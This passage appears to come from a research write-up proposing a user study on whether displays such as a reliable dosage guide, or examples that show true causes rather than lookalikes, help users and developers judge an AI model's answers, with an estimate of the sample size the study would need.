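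People in the role of user would see a mix of right and wrong answers and decide which to accept. They would also need a display showing a passage from a reliable dosage guide. The score would be the share of correct decisions, with confidence and preference recorded separately.

Such a study would have to be much larger than most of those above. If each person made one decision, it would need about 385 people per display to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct. Having each person make several decisions would lower that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

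If Fok and Weld's argument is right, the dosage guide should help users most. Developers should be the most likely to benefit from seeing true causes rather than lookalikes, because they have to work out where the model will fail next. If lookalikes helped developers just as much, keyword search would be the better way to find examples for them, since it needs far less computing.
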